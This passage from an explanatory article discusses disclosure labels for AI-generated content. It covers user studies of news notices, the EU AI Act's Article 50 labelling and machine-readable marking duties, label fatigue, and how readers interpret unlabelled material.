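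The experiment measured people's understanding of how the articles were produced. It did not test their trust or their ability to spot errors. Readers who know that ChatGPT did the research may have a better idea of where to look for mistakes, but that helps them find mistakes only if they check.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act has made some of these notices compulsory in the EU since 2 August 2026. Chatbot makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text meant to inform the public about matters of public interest, must disclose that AI generated or altered them. The information must be clear and must reach people no later than when they first encounter the system or the material.

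A notice that appears only when readers hover or click would be hard to reconcile with that last rule. Under the article, publishers can choose whether to add a second layer describing what the AI did. The law requires something like the single line in the news experiment, although most participants wanted the paragraph.

The exception for text matters more than the choice between a short and a detailed notice. A publisher doesn't have to disclose AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. According to both paragraphs in the news experiment, people had reviewed the articles, so a real outlet could probably have printed them without a notice. Kusters and colleagues point to research showing that readers want to know about AI involvement even after human review.

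According to the European Commission, Article 50 also requires companies whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format. Exceptions include source code and short sequences of numbers or letters. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that an amending law has deferred this duty to 2 December 2026. Readers can't see these marks, but a platform could detect them and label a picture even if the person who posted it had not.

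The European Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that the guidelines will apply only after they are formally adopted in all EU languages. The duties come from the Act, so they don't depend on this adoption. There is also a code of practice on labelling. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, includes "AI-generated" icons proposed by the Commission.

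An icon is quick to recognise and needs no translation, but readers can easily infer too much from it. Kusters and colleagues cite research in which readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no person had been involved. They also cite a finding that users prefer pictograms together with explicit details about how AI was used. Researchers testing the icons should therefore ask people what they think AI did and what they conclude when the icon is missing, as well as whether they noticed or liked it.

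### Too many labels, or too few

One objection to compulsory notices is that people will stop noticing them. Prajod and colleagues told all 40 participants in their news experiment to read the notice before the article, but six missed or skipped it in at least one session. The researchers excluded these six, so the results describe only people who read the notices. Six of the remaining participants thought readers would probably skip the long version, and some compared it to cookie notices, which people accept without reading.

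This shows that people overlook notices, but not that they do so more often over time. Each session lasted about ten minutes, and habituation could take weeks. Kusters and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to consent banners, which is a reasonable warning. However, those banners block the page until the reader dismisses them, while a line above an article requires no action. Researchers could measure habituation directly by showing people notices for a month and occasionally asking whether the last article had one.

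Frequent notices also carry less information, even for people who read every one. Almost all participants in the news experiment already believed that journalists use AI. If 95 of 100 articles carry the same notice, it can't help a reader decide which of the 95 to check. Notices would be rarer and more informative if an outlet reserved them for articles that AI mostly wrote.

But fewer labels worsen another problem, that people may take unlabelled material to be authentic. Chen and colleagues' interviews provide some evidence of this. Students tended to mistake unlabelled AI content for human work, and to doubt labelled content too much. The experiment could not measure the effect because each group saw labels on either everything or nothing. Researchers would need to show one group a mixture of labelled and unlabelled posts, show another group the same posts without labels, and compare how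 much each group trusted the posts that were unlabelled for both.

Trusting unlabelled material somewhat more can be reasonable. If 40 of 100 posts are AI-generated and 30 of those are labelled, 10 of the 70 unlabelled posts are AI-generated, or 14%, compared with 40% before labelling began. But as with voluntary product labels, those with the most to hide are the most likely to leave the label off, so those 10 posts could include most of the harmful fakes. The other 60 posts may also be false, since people can write false news too.

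The EU's exception for reviewed text adds to the confusion, because a missing notice can mean that AI wrote nothing or that an editor approved what it wrote. One participant in the news experiment suggested putting a short notice on articles made entirely by people. That would remove the ambiguity if outlets used it honestly, but readers would have to trust them, because software can't yet reliably detect AI-written text.
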